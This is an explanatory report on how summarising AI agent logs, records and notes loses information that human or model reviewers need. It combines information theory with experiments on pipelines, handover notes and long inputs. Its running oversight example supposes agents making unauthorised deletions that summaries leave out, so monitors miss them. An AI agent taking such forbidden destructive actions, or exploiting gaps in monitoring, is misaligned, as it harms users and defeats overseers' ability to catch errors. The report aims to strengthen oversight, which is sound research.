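A good summary brings a limited reader closer to the limit I(Y;Z) without raising it.

Usable information is an average, and a summary that helps on average can mislead in a particular case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single cases. It compares the probability a reader gives to the true answer with and without the input, and is negative when the input lowers that probability. For one of the 30 hidden deletions, the reviewer puts the chance of a deletion at 1% before reading the summary and 0.30% after. The summary's value in that case is log₂(0.0030/0.01), or about −1.7 bits.

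### Epiplexity

Xu and colleagues measure what a limited reader can extract about a particular question. In January 2026, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a measure of what a limited learner can take from data when nobody has fixed a question, with the choice of training data for AI models in mind. They consider every program P that can assign probabilities to the data X within a time limit T. The best one minimises

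length of P + average of log₂(1/P(X)),

which is the number of bits needed to write down the program and then encode the data with its help. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of the data, meaning the structure that the learner can find. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to that learner.

A fixed calculation can make data look more random to a reader with limited computing time, without any new random input. A pseudorandom generator, for example, expands a short random seed of k bits into a much longer string of n bits, which still has only k bits of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that to any reader whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length, the string has nearly n bits of randomness and almost no structure.

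Computation can also produce learnable structure. The game-playing program AlphaZero became superhuman using only the rules and its own practice. Finzi and colleagues argue that it is misleading to say that such a program learned nothing because the rules already implied everything. They also point out that the order of the data affects what a limited learner can learn, even though it doesn't change the entropy. Language models, for instance, learn English better from left to right than backwards. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) sees the same idea behind epiplexity and usable information, that what data contain differs from what a limited observer can get out of them.

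AlphaZero could work out good strategies because the rules of a game determine which moves are good. But if a summary leaves out a deletion, further computation on the summary can't establish whether the deletion took place, because the summary doesn't contain the information needed to tell.

### How long inputs affect models

Current models can fail to use much of the information in a text. In *General Decision Models*, Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that picks from fixed options instead of writing text, alongside the language models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3. All three became less accurate as the input grew. On one set of tasks, Jev's accuracy fell from 93.5% for inputs of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens to 74.5% at around 20,000. The models made least use of evidence in the middle of the text.

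Researchers disagree about the cause. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, placed irrelevant text between the evidence and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, the small model Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the evidence exactly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU questions, yet its accuracy fell by 24.2%. Accuracy also fell when they hid the irrelevant text from the model but kept the distance between evidence and question the same. They concluded that input length itself lowers accuracy. The size of the effect varied widely between models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o's MMLU score fell by 1 point and Claude 3.5's by 67.6.

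Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, blames competing statements instead. Liu asked five small open models to find a code number in a text. With neutral filler, one model stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with statements in the same form as the evidence, that model's accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. Most of the drop came from statements that gave a different number for the same item. Hiding the neutral filler, as Du and colleagues had done, lowered accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving it visible did not lower accuracy at all. The hidden-filler test may therefore measure the effect of an unnatural gap in the input. Blank space did lower one model's MMLU score in Liu's tests, so length may still affect reasoning, even if it doesn't affect simple lookup.

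Agent logs contain many conflicting statements. An agent may edit a file ten times, or report that a test failed and later that it passed. If Liu's result holds for larger models and real logs, removing outdated entries would help a reviewer more than removing the same amount of unrelated text.

Models have particular trouble when an answer depends on most of the input. *Oolong* (2025) introduced a test of this, and nearly every model scored below 50 at 128,000 tokens. In *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026), GPT-5 scored 59.2 on that test's artificial tasks when it received the whole text at once, and 81.4 when several agents running the same model worked through the text in parts. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab stored the text in a programming environment, where GPT-5 could search it and pass portions to a smaller model. Their hardest task asked about pairs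 of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens, far below GPT-5's limit of 272,000. GPT-5 had access to every fact it needed both times, but it scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly and 58 when it could work through the stored copy.

Long inputs are less of a problem for more recent models, though how much they matter still depends on the question. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks and improves its work by using its own notes. Agentpedia, citing Anthropic's system card, reports scores for the related Mythos 5 on GraphWalks, a test of tracing links through a network written out in the input. The model scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million on one type of question, and 97.5 at a million on another.

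### The same reader with a record and with a digest

Comparisons of full records with summaries give mixed results. Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues' small predictor scored 0.674 with raw discharge notes, 0.689 with general-purpose summaries, and 0.704 with summaries from a summariser trained to reduce the predictor's errors. In a test on medical records by He and colleagues, a pipeline with a summariser scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o did with the full text. In *DistillNote* (2025), however, summaries 36% to 79% shorter than the notes lowered performance in predicting heart failure by 1.2% to 4.0%.

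Summaries did more damage in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which tested agents on tasks with up to 32 dependent steps. Each time the number of steps doubled, the odds of success fell by about 36% for agents with their full context and by about half for agents with a compressed one. Padding the context with extra text also lowered success but did not make the decline significantly steeper. Compression hurt these agents more than extra text did, perhaps because later steps needed details that nobody could have identified in advance.

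People also struggle with long records. In the three user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of an agent's actions. One possible reason is the dilution effect (*The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*). When people receive weak evidence on top of strong evidence for the same conclusion, they often become less confident in it, as if they were averaging the evidence instead of adding it up. Hundreds of mildly suspicious lines in a log could therefore make a reviewer less confident that one alarming line indicates a problem.

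Better organisation can help a reviewer without removing any detail. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built a display that arranges a coding agent's actions into a structured overview and lets the user open the details of each step. In a controlled study, people understood the agent's work and diagnosed its errors better with this display than with ordinary logs. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a study with eight participants in which the share of questions answered correctly rose from 80% with a standard display to 93% with a more organised one. Those questions asked people to look up and understand what an agent had done, which is easier than noticing a problem nobody has pointed out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites research by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface designed to help people find errors improved their confidence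 more than their accuracy.

### Absent or buried?

A detail that a reviewer misses may be absent from the reviewer's material or buried in it. It is absent if the material would have been the same had the detail been different. In that case, more time, a stronger model or a second opinion on the same material will not reveal it, and the reviewer needs another source of information about the case. If the material would have been different, the detail is buried, and a more patient or more capable reader could find it.

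Someone who has the source record can find the missed detail there, then search for it in the material the reviewer received. If it is there, they can show the reviewer that passage next to the question. If the reviewer then answers correctly, they had missed a detail buried in the material. Du and colleagues used a similar remedy when they had GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence before answering, which raised its scores on a long-input test by up to 4%.

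Failing to find a detail in a summary does not prove that the detail is absent, because a reviewer may be able to infer it from several lines together. Proving that it is absent requires two records that have the same summary but need different verdicts.

The two kinds of failure also appear as separate terms in the average penalty for a limited reader of the summary:

H_F(Y|Z) = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|Z) + [H_F(Y|Z) − H(Y|Z)].

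Here H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains even with the full record, I(Y;X|Z) is the loss from absent details, and the difference in brackets is the loss from buried ones.

Suppose a tired reviewer reads the 10,000 summaries and reports 62 of the 100 unauthorised deletions. The summaries mentioned 70, so the reviewer missed 8 that were mentioned and 30 that were not. A more careful reader of the summaries could find the 8, but someone would have to open the logs or consult another source, such as the storage service's list, to find the other 30.

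## Can a stronger reviewer make up for a weak summariser?

A stronger reviewer can find details buried in a summary, but not details missing from it. So how much a better reviewer helps depends on how often summaries bury details and how often they omit them. Several experiments measure this by changing one part of a pipeline and keeping the rest fixed.

### A larger summariser or a larger reviewer

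He et al. compared the two options. Their main test used LongHealth, a set of invented medical records for 20 patients. Each patient's record is about 5,000 to 6,800 words long and comes with 20 questions. The summariser received a record and a question, and was told to keep only what was needed to answer the question, without giving the answer. The reviewer then answered from the summary, and GPT-4o-mini marked its answers.

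The experiments varied the size of both models, measured in parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. Enlarging a Qwen-2.5 summariser from 1.5 billion parameters (rounded to 1B in the headline result) to 7 billion raised accuracy by 60% of its earlier level. Enlarging the reviewer from 70 billion to 405 billion added at most 12%, and only about 1% on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company reports. The larger summariser also wrote much shorter summaries, so each one took only 1.3% more computation.

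The data processing inequality leads us to expect this levelling off, because a reviewer who already uses nearly everything in a summary has little to gain from being stronger.

However, the comparison was uneven because the 1.5-billion-parameter summariser was very weak, while the 70-billion-parameter reviewer was already good. Reviewer size did matter at the lower end, where accuracy rose as the reviewer grew from 1 billion parameters to between 8 and 70 billion. The result therefore supports improving the weaker stage first. In many products this is the summariser, because developers choose a cheap model for it.

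The reviewer also matters more when it influences what the summaries contain. In a separate test, the reviewer planned web searches, told the summarisers what to look for and wrote a report from their answers. Larger reviewers consistently wrote better reports.

A larger summariser is not always better either. He and colleagues found that the model family affected accuracy more than size did. *When Less is More* (2026) covers models from 0.6 billion to 90 billion parameters that were trained to compress text. The larger ones did better on their training objective, but their compressed versions were less faithful to the source.

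### Why the reviewer could not repair the errors

He and colleagues give an example of each kind of summariser error: a wrong answer, no answer and missing details.

One question was when doctors had first diagnosed a patient's heart disease. The record mentions a heart attack in 1989, but the summary gave October 1995, the date of other diagnoses. An alert reader might have suspected an error, because according to the summary a kidney biopsy had revealed the heart disease, but nobody could have worked out the year 1989 from the summary.

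Another question was about a heart procedure in May 1995. The record listed it under "Other Diagnoses", but the summary described a hospital stay in March 2020 instead. The third example was about where a patient's cancer had spread. The record listed seven parts of the body, including the lungs, liver and bones. The summary mentioned two and covered the rest with "multiple metastases". The reviewer answered that the cancer was in those two places and "multiple unspecified locations", which was about as good an answer as the summary allowed.

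A reviewer can recover some of what a summary left out if it can question a summariser that still has the record. When He and colleagues let a 405-billion-parameter reviewer put follow-up questions to a 3-billion-parameter summariser with access to the record, the second round brought in more information about the record, but a third round added nothing.

### Estimating the information in a summary

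He and colleagues also wanted to measure a summary's quality without running the whole pipeline. They estimated the mutual information between the record X and the summary Z. For a summary z written from a record x, the calculation is

log₂[ p(z|x) / average of p(z|x′) ],

where p(z|x) is the probability that a model would write exactly z from x, and the average runs over N records, including x itself. The estimate is the mean of this quantity over many summaries. On LongHealth, they used 20 records and 20 summaries of each.

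If a summary is equally likely to have come from any of the 20 records, the ratio is 1 and the score is 0 bits. A summary that fits five records equally well, including its own, and none of the other 15, scores 2 bits. A summary that could only have come from its own record gets the highest possible score, log₂(20), or about 4.3 bits.

The calculation needs the probability of every word, and very small models sometimes gave high probabilities to nonsense. He and colleagues therefore mostly used a second model, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, to calculate the probabilities. Changing this second model moved all the estimates up or down together but did not change the trend.

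The estimate measures how well a summary identifies its record, not how well it answers a question. A summary that gave a patient's name and one hospital stay could score the full 4.3 bits and still omit the procedure in May 1995. He and colleagues included the question when they calculated the probabilities, but the estimate does not use the correct answer. In the agent-session example, a summary that names the project folder might identify the log exactly but omit the deleted backups. In the proof's notation, a large I(X;Z) does not guarantee a large I(Y;Z).

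The estimate also cannot show which of two summarisers is better once both reach the cap. The largest Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-3 summarisers reached it on LongHealth, and models with only 3 billion parameters reached it on FinanceBench.

Estimates of how much information a summariser keeps are useful for comparing weak summarisers, because those that keep more in general tend to keep more of what matters. On a collection of web pages, higher estimates went with lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.84), where perplexity measures how unexpected the correct answer is to a model that has read the summary. This correlation is between averages, so it does not show whether a summariser keeps a particular rare detail.

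### When a summary beats the full record

The LongHealth pipeline, with summarisers of 7 to 8 billion parameters, scored 4 points higher than GPT-4o reading the records itself. This may seem to contradict the theorem, which *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses to argue that one model with the full context can always do at least as well as a pipeline.

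*PACE* (2026) argues that this holds in practice only if the single model has the same total reasoning budget as the pipeline and doesn't reason worse on longer inputs. GPT-4o had no summariser doing extra work for it, and it may have missed details in the records, some of which the summariser made easier to find. The lead is also small for a test with 20 patients, and on FinanceBench similar summarisers reached only 97% of the accuracy GPT-4o achieved with the original text.

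Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, examined how this trade-off depends on the model reading the text. They gave 20 models the same 500 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Each model answered each question once from the ten original paragraphs and once from a shortened version that was the same for every model.

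The strongest model scored 31.8 points more than the weakest with the original paragraphs, but only 7.8 points more with the shortened text. Shortening raised the weakest model's score by 23.8 points and lowered the strongest model's by 0.2. It helped the weak model find evidence that the strong model could already find in the original.

The average combines gains and losses. Across all 20 models, shortening corrected 19.1% of all answers but made 35.7% of the previously right answers wrong. A company that switched to a better reviewer but kept this summariser would see only about a quarter of the improvement. The plausible range for that share is about zero to 38%, and the share depends heavily on the tool. EXIT, another program for shortening text, preserved 83.6% of the strongest model's lead on the same questions.

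### What a stage loses without the original problem

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, kept the models and instructions fixed and changed only the information each stage received. They tested 21 open-weight models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of two mathematics tests, MATH-500 and GSM-Hard.

Bu and colleagues' main pipeline used the same model for all four stages. The first stage listed the quantities in the problem and identified the question, a later one set up the calculation, and the last gave the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each stage after the first received only the previous stage's output. In the full version, each stage also received the original problem. Showing a later stage the source record again alongside the earlier stage's output is called re-grounding. They call the difference in accuracy between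 the two versions the decomposition tax.

The largest tax in their main tests was 40.5 points, for the model gemma-3-12B on MATH-500:

| How gemma-3-12B worked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Four stages, each with only the previous output | 15.0% |
| Four stages, each also with the original problem | 55.5% |
| A single call with the original problem | 79.5% |

On MATH-500, 17 of the 20 models tested with this pipeline had a tax clearly above zero, as did 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard.

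Every stage of the full version had the problem text, so missing text cannot explain the remaining 24-point gap between the full version and the single call. Dividing up the work seems to lower performance in itself, perhaps because each stage has to follow a narrow instruction. Across all comparisons where a single call clearly beat the strict pipeline, re-grounding typically recovered 63% of the difference.

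The full version gives the model more text to read, so Bu and colleagues tested whether length alone could help. For three models on GSM-Hard, they replaced all but at most one word of the problem with blanks, keeping its layout and word count. This placebo added at least 60% as many tokens as real re-grounding, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. They did not run the placebo on MATH-500 or test whether the strict pipeline would match the full version if it could use the same number of tokens for more reasoning or a second attempt.

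Half of a mathematics problem often contains much less than half of the problem's information about the answer. Showing half of the words recovered almost nothing, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40% of what the whole problem did. The same thing happened in the connector example, where neither fact was useful without the other.

### Keeping the relationships

Suppose a problem reads "Ann has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many do they have together?" The answer is 16. If Ben instead has three times as many as Ann, the answer is 48. A first stage that lists only the quantities and the question might write "12 apples, 3 times, find the total" for both problems. No later stage could determine from that summary alone which problem it came from, however good it was at arithmetic.

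Bu and colleagues tested a remedy for this in a three-stage pipeline. They instructed a stage to pass on "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked". A second version of the instruction added "every relationship stated between them". They also varied whether the stage wrote a list or prose. The table gives the decomposition tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| Instruction | Prose | List |
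|---|---|---|
| Quantities and question only | 11.5 | 36.5 |
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |

For lists, the extra words lowered the tax on MATH-500 for all nine models in this test, and on GSM-Hard for three of four. For gemma-3-12B, changing a few words in one prompt avoided most of the loss without using a larger model at any stage.

The phrase "numerical quantities" seems to have caused part of the problem. When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage pipeline without mathematical terms, the tax on lists fell by 11.5 to 35 points for the seven models that had one. But similar rewording did not remove the tax in the four-stage pipeline.

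### Re-grounding after the loss

Showing the full record to every stage can be expensive, so a developer may be able to do so for only one. The earliest stage is a plausible choice because everything else builds on it. Bu and colleagues tested this with a pipeline whose first stage restated the problem in full. The second stage condensed it to a list, and the third worked from the list.

On both tests, re-grounding the third stage worked better than re-grounding the second for all seven models. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the third stage raised accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 25 points for re-grounding every stage. Re-grounding the second stage lowered accuracy by 2.5 points.

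The theory explains why the repair belongs after the condensing stage. A later stage that receives the problem along with the condensed list recovers everything the list left out. If the condensing stage receives the problem again instead, the next stage still gets only a list and lacks whatever that list omits.

The theorem allows for some benefit from an earlier repair, since a summariser with a poor copy of the record might write a better summary if it had the original. In this pipeline, however, the first stage had already restated the problem, so the second had little to gain. The theorem also gives no reason to expect harm, yet the earlier repair lowered scores on MATH-500 for all seven models, by 0.5 to 7 points. On GSM-Hard it lowered them for only three of the seven. The extra text may have distracted the models from their instruction.

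Ao and colleagues likewise found that access to source records improved the decisions of language agents that already made the best use of the reports they received. In the agent-session example, a summariser that read each log again with the same instructions would probably leave out the same deletions. Showing the reviewer the logs would reveal all 100 deletions, but the reviewer would then have to read all 10,000 logs, which the summaries were meant to avoid.

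### Can more reasoning replace the missing text?

Bu and colleagues also compared a receiving stage that could output only an arithmetic expression with one that could first reason step by step. In a four-stage pipeline, allowing this reasoning lowered the tax for 10 of 11 models on each test. A later stage can therefore recover part of the loss by making better use of the message it receives.

A stronger rule, fixed before testing, predicted that a stage free to reason would not need the original problem, while a stage that could output only an expression would. Tests on new pipelines refuted it. For gemma-3-12B on GSM-Hard, restoring the original problem added 46 points at the stage that could reason and 9 at the stage that could not, so freedom to reason did not make up for the missing facts. The reasoning stage may have needed the text most because it was also the stage that solved the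 problem.

### Distances between texts

A summary can also blur the difference between cases without leaving out any obvious fact. Fernandez (2026), in *Semantic Register Compression in Multi-Agent LLM Cascades*, studied this in a three-stage pipeline. A collector rewrites a political claim as a neutral report, an evaluator assesses the report, and a decider rates how true the claim is. The decider sees only the evaluator's assessment.

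The first sample had 50 claims, ten for each of five ratings from "pants on fire" to "mostly true". With GPT-4.1-mini, the pipeline rated 90% of them half-true or barely true and none mostly true. In a sample of 500 claims, 91.4% received one of those two middle ratings. The ratings varied more when a single model read the claims directly.

Such concentrated verdicts cannot carry much information. The verdicts on the 50 claims have an entropy of about 1.5 bits, while identifying one of five equally common ratings takes 2.3 bits. The low entropy does not show which stage lost the information, because the decider may have ignored distinctions that were still in the assessment.

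To find where the loss occurred, Fernandez turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Fernandez then averaged the embeddings of claims with the same true rating and measured the distances between these averages. The mean distance was 0.1480 for the original claims, 0.1484 after the collector and 0.1328 after the evaluator, which is 10.3% lower than for the original claims.

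The first version of the paper gave this fall as 41.7%, because some of the experiments had used Italian prompts with English texts. Correcting this error also changed the figure for medical triage from 20.0% to 9.1%, and an update changed the figure for film-review sentiment from 27.2% to 28.2%. These two tests used only 50 examples each, and the triage cases were synthetic.

When the evaluator looked for reasons to believe a claim instead of criticising it, the distance rose by 45%, from 0.1415 to 0.2052. This need not mean that the evaluator added information, because rewording alone can increase the distance. In the example of the agent sessions, suppose each summary's embedding were a single number, 1 if the summary mentioned a deletion and 0 if it didn't. The average would be 0.7 for bad sessions and 0 for clean ones, so the distance would be 0.7. If another stage rewrote each mention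 in more alarming language and its number rose to 3, the distance would triple to 2.1, but the 30 bad sessions whose summaries left out the deletion would still be at 0, the same as the clean ones.

The distance between embeddings can also fall without any loss of information. If all the evaluator's texts follow the same template, their embeddings may be close together even though one word in each text gives the correct rating. Mutual information depends on whether a reader can tell the texts apart, not on how far apart their embeddings are. A 10.3% fall in distance therefore doesn't mean that 10.3% of the information was lost.

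The evaluator could have added side information from its training, because a language model may know whether a political claim is true without relying on the collector's report. The distances do not show whether this happened.

Chance may also account for much of the measured distance. Before any evaluator had rewritten the text, the distance was about 0.43 in samples with ten claims per rating and 0.14 to 0.15 in samples with 100. If the ratings made no difference to the embeddings, ten times as many claims would shrink the distance by a factor of √10 (about 3.2), from 0.43 to about 0.14, close to the measured values.

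Fernandez acknowledges that the study did not control for style, length or shared wording. Fernandez also suggests training a classifier to recover the true rating from the texts before and after the evaluator. This would be a better test because it would measure usable information directly.

### From small models to frontier reviewers

Small open-weight models suit this kind of research because researchers can run them thousands of times, keep every setting fixed and read the probabilities that the estimator needs. Mathematics problems also work well because a program can check the answers, and the problems usually contain everything needed to solve them. These conditions let researchers attribute a drop in accuracy to one change in the pipeline.

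The size of the loss is much harder to generalise to a frontier model reviewing an agent's log. In a short mathematics problem, almost every phrase matters and appears only once. A log may contain evidence of a deletion in the command, its output and a later error message, so a summariser has several chances to detect it. Bu and colleagues found a smaller loss on a non-mathematical task in all four comparisons, although they tested only two models.

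Other differences could make the loss larger in oversight. A log can be thousands of times longer than a mathematics problem, so a summary has to leave out far more. The summarisers in the tests by He and colleagues were usually given the question in advance, which is often impossible in oversight. The failures that matter most are also rare, so average accuracy can hide them.

Newer models have reduced the loss but not removed it. The three newest models that Bu and colleagues tested had an average tax of 23.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 33.8 for three older ones. The newer model gemma-4-12B solved 86.5% of the problems in a single call but only 45.0% in the strict pipeline. Re-grounding every stage raised the pipeline's score to 82.0%.

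*KEEP-Bench* (Man, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger reader, GPT-5.2, on 200 questions about invented people, places and organisations, so that it could not fill gaps from memory. Each question was ambiguous and had two correct answers, and the model had to give both. At a high reasoning setting, it succeeded on 94.0% of questions with the original texts and 96.0% with summaries that kept every necessary fact. When the summary had lost or distorted at least one of those facts, it succeeded on 11.5%. The test used only questions for which at least one summariser had kept every necessary fact, so these figures do not show how often summaries fail. They do show that a capable reader can answer about as well from a complete summary as from the original text, but can rarely make up for facts that the summary lost or distorted.

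*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models, including the recent gpt-6.1-sol, on tasks in which an agent has to learn the rules of a simulated world and leave notes for its successor. All six did worse with a predecessor's notes than with their own memory. In later attempts, gpt-6.1-sol reached the goal 57% of the time with notes and 74% with its own memory. With notes, the two strongest models lost 19% and 26% of the benefit of memory, while the others lost 30% to 48%. The same model wrote and read the notes, so the strongest models' smaller losses could come from better notes, better reading or both.

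## How does the loss grow over several stages?

Many pipelines condense the same material more than once. Anthropic's monitoring of computer use did so twice, and an agent may compact its context many times during one task. The total loss depends on how much each stage loses and on whether successive stages tend to lose the same things.

### Two calculations

Suppose each stage keeps 90% of the decision-relevant details it receives, independently of the other stages. Then n stages keep 0.9ⁿ of the details, so five stages keep 59%. In the example of the 10,000 agent sessions, the summaries mention 70 of the 100 unauthorised deletions. If a second summariser condensed those summaries and kept 70% of the mentions, 49 would remain. A third summariser working at the same rate would leave about 34.

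The second calculation is about errors, using the earlier example in which people passed on the result of a coin toss and each misheard one call in ten. Each listener multiplies the difference between the probabilities of a right and a wrong answer by 0.8, so the nth listener is wrong with probability (1 − 0.8ⁿ)/2. The information about the toss falls from 0.53 bits after one listener to 0.08 after five.

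| Stages | Details kept, if each stage keeps 90% | Bits left about the coin, if each stage errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 59% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.008 |

The fifth listener is still right 66% of the time, but a blind guess would be right 50% of the time.

Errors lose more information than visible gaps. If each listener instead failed to hear one call in ten and passed on "I don't know", the fifth would have the correct answer in 59% of cases and would know when it was missing, so 0.59 bits would get through. An omission from a summary is usually closer to an error, because the reader can't see that anything is missing.

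### Strong data processing inequalities

The data processing inequality allows for a stage that loses nothing. A strong data processing inequality sets a minimum loss. In a chain U → X → Y, it has the form

I(U;Y) ≤ η · I(U;X).

The number η is the contraction coefficient of the step from X to Y, and it lies between 0 and 1. *Generalization Bounds for Noisy Iterative Algorithms Using Properties of Additive Noise Channels* (2021) explains that the inequality is called strong when η is below 1. If every stage has the same η, at most a fraction ηⁿ of the information remains after n stages.

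For a stage that flips a yes-or-no answer with probability p, η is (1 − 2p)². With p = 0.1, η is 0.64, so five listeners can preserve at most 0.64⁵, or 0.107, of the coin's 1 bit. The actual figure is 0.079 because each listener preserves less than the 64% maximum. The second listener preserves 60% of the first one's information, and the fifth preserves 63% of the fourth's.

*A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) implies that two yes-or-no variables with a coefficient of 0.64 share at most 0.53 bits, which is the amount the coin and the first listener's answer share. The paper's coefficient also accounts for how common each answer is.

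Repeating the message slows the loss. *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks* (2015) uses a running example of a message with several symbols, any of which may flip. If everyone in the coin relay calls the result three times and each listener goes with the majority, the error rate per listener drops from 10% to 2.8%. After five listeners, 0.46 bits remain instead of 0.08. Mentioning a deletion twice in a summary may protect it similarly, unless the next summariser removes the second mention as a duplicate.

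These inequalities give only a weak bound for a summariser as a whole. Its coefficient η is below 1 only if every pair of records could lead to the same summary. A log of a database job and a log of a website job will practically always have different summaries, so η is 1 or very close to it, and ηⁿ hardly falls. The summariser may still lose most of the information about deletions. To get a useful bound on that loss, someone would have to estimate the coefficient for deletions specifically.

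### When retention rates do not multiply

Multiplying retention rates assumes that every detail is equally likely to be lost at every stage. But a detail that survives one summary may be the kind that survives the next one too. Suppose 80% of the details in a record are prominent and every stage keeps them, while the other 20% are minor and each stage keeps half of those it receives. The first stage then keeps 90% of all the details. After five stages, 80.6% remain, compared with the 59% you would get by assuming that every stage keeps 90%.

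The same holds whenever each detail has its own fixed chance r of surviving a stage. The share of details that survives n stages is then the average of rⁿ, which is never less than the nth power of the average r. Multiplying the average survival rate across stages therefore gives the worst case for such a pipeline.

The pipeline's high overall retention hides the loss of minor details, of which only about 3% survive. These could include a deletion, which a summariser may well treat as minor if it takes up one line in a long and otherwise successful session.

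Stages with different priorities can lose more information than multiplying their separate retention rates predicts. If one stage keeps only the results of a task and the next keeps only the actions, each may retain half of a typical record, but together they retain nothing. Testing each stage separately would miss this, so the total loss has to be measured by comparing the source record with the last stage's output.

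### The Telephone Theorem

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth considered what is left of a message after a very large number of stages, as in the children's game of Telephone. His Telephone Theorem assumes that each message depends on the original only through the message before it, and that the first message contains a finite amount of information about the original.

The proof begins with the data processing inequality, under which information about the original can never increase from one stage to the next. It also cannot fall below zero, so it must level off. Late in the chain, each stage therefore loses almost no information, and someone who has one message will hold almost the same beliefs about the original as someone who has the next. The remaining information must be in some feature that each stage passes on nearly unchanged. In the children's game, this might be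 the length of the message, even when all its words are wrong.

A long chain can lose some information without losing all of it if the error rate falls quickly from stage to stage. In the coin relay, a constant error rate of 10% eventually destroys everything. But if the first listener mishears 10% of calls, the second 1%, the third 0.1%, and so on, about 0.50 bits survive however long the chain becomes, even though no listener is perfect. The popular claim that a long chain either keeps information perfectly or loses it all fits the constant-error case but is too strong as a general rule.

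Copies can have the same effect. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match a third, each with a small random error in length, and throws the original away. They then cut two new pieces to match each of those, and so on. Each cut adds an error, but the number of strings doubles every round, and the errors partly cancel in the average. The average length stays at least as accurate as a single cut after any number of rounds.

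The theorem does not specify how much information survives or how soon the loss levels off, whether a pipeline has two stages or five. It holds for a chain of perfect copies and also for one that loses everything at the first step. It doesn't apply if a later stage can go back to the source or have an earlier stage repeat something.

### Eight generations of notes

Yibo Liu's *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* separates the effect of repeated summarising from other causes. In this November study, agents did worse with a predecessor's notes than with their own memory. The study uses 56 worlds, which are small text programs with hidden rules. One of them has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The lamps indicate how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation and the other completes it. The attempt ends if the agent takes too long. The agent sees only the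 lamps changing and its attempts ending, and has to work out why.

Each attempt, or life, earns up to five marks. The layout and starting values change between lives but the rules do not, so a successor needs the rules and gains nothing from a list of moves. For each world, the designers wrote a note of at most 300 characters that states all the rules. All six models averaged at least 4.61 marks with this note, and none averaged more than 2.21 without any help. A note of this length can therefore hold all the rules in a form the models can act on.

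Yibo Liu compared four ways of playing eight lives in a row:

- **Relay:** eight agents play one life each. Each receives only the previous agent's 300-character note, and writes the next note from that note and its own life.
- **Relay with full-record notes:** each agent again receives only 300 characters, but the writer of the note can also read the records of all earlier lives.
- **Record relay:** each agent receives the complete records of all earlier lives and no note.
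- **Memory:** a single agent plays all eight lives and keeps its whole history.

Each arrangement differs from the next in only one respect, so the differences between their scores split the total loss into three parts. The table gives these parts in marks, averaged over lives five to eight, for the ten worlds where each model lost the most.

| Model | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly | Share of the loss due to repeated compression |
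|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 82% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 | 70% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 40% |

Replacing the agent caused no loss that the experiment could detect. With the complete records, new agents running gpt-6-astra did slightly better than the one that had played all the lives. For the two stronger models, most of the loss came from basing each note on the previous one. The weaker gpt-5.6-terra gained less from notes written from the full record, probably because it was worse at summarising a long record.

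Choosing the worlds with the largest losses probably exaggerates the effect, since some of them may have had unusually poor relay runs. But the effect also appears over all 56 worlds, where full-record notes recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks that gpt-6.1-sol lost (about 61%). For gpt-6-astra, they recovered 0.45 of the 0.54 marks lost over 29 worlds.

Better instructions for writing the notes had little effect on the score. On its ten worlds, gpt-6.1-sol scored 1.65 marks with ordinary notes, 1.98 when the prompt told writers to revise the old note, and 1.57 when writers had to list what they had confirmed, ruled out and left open. It scored 3.47 with notes written from the full record. Ordinary notes of 1,500 characters did about as well, at 3.83, because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

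The notes gained facts as well as losing them at each step. When a note had a fact right, the next note also had it right in 89% of cases for gpt-6.1-sol and 87% for gpt-6-astra. When a fact was absent, the next note supplied it in only 14% and 15% of cases. At the gpt-6.1-sol rates, gains and losses would balance when notes contained about 56% of the facts. In the experiment, the share rose from 30% after the first life to about 50% by the fifth and then stopped rising. These rates are averages over all facts, so they do not show whether a fact that has survived several notes is more likely to be kept than a new one.

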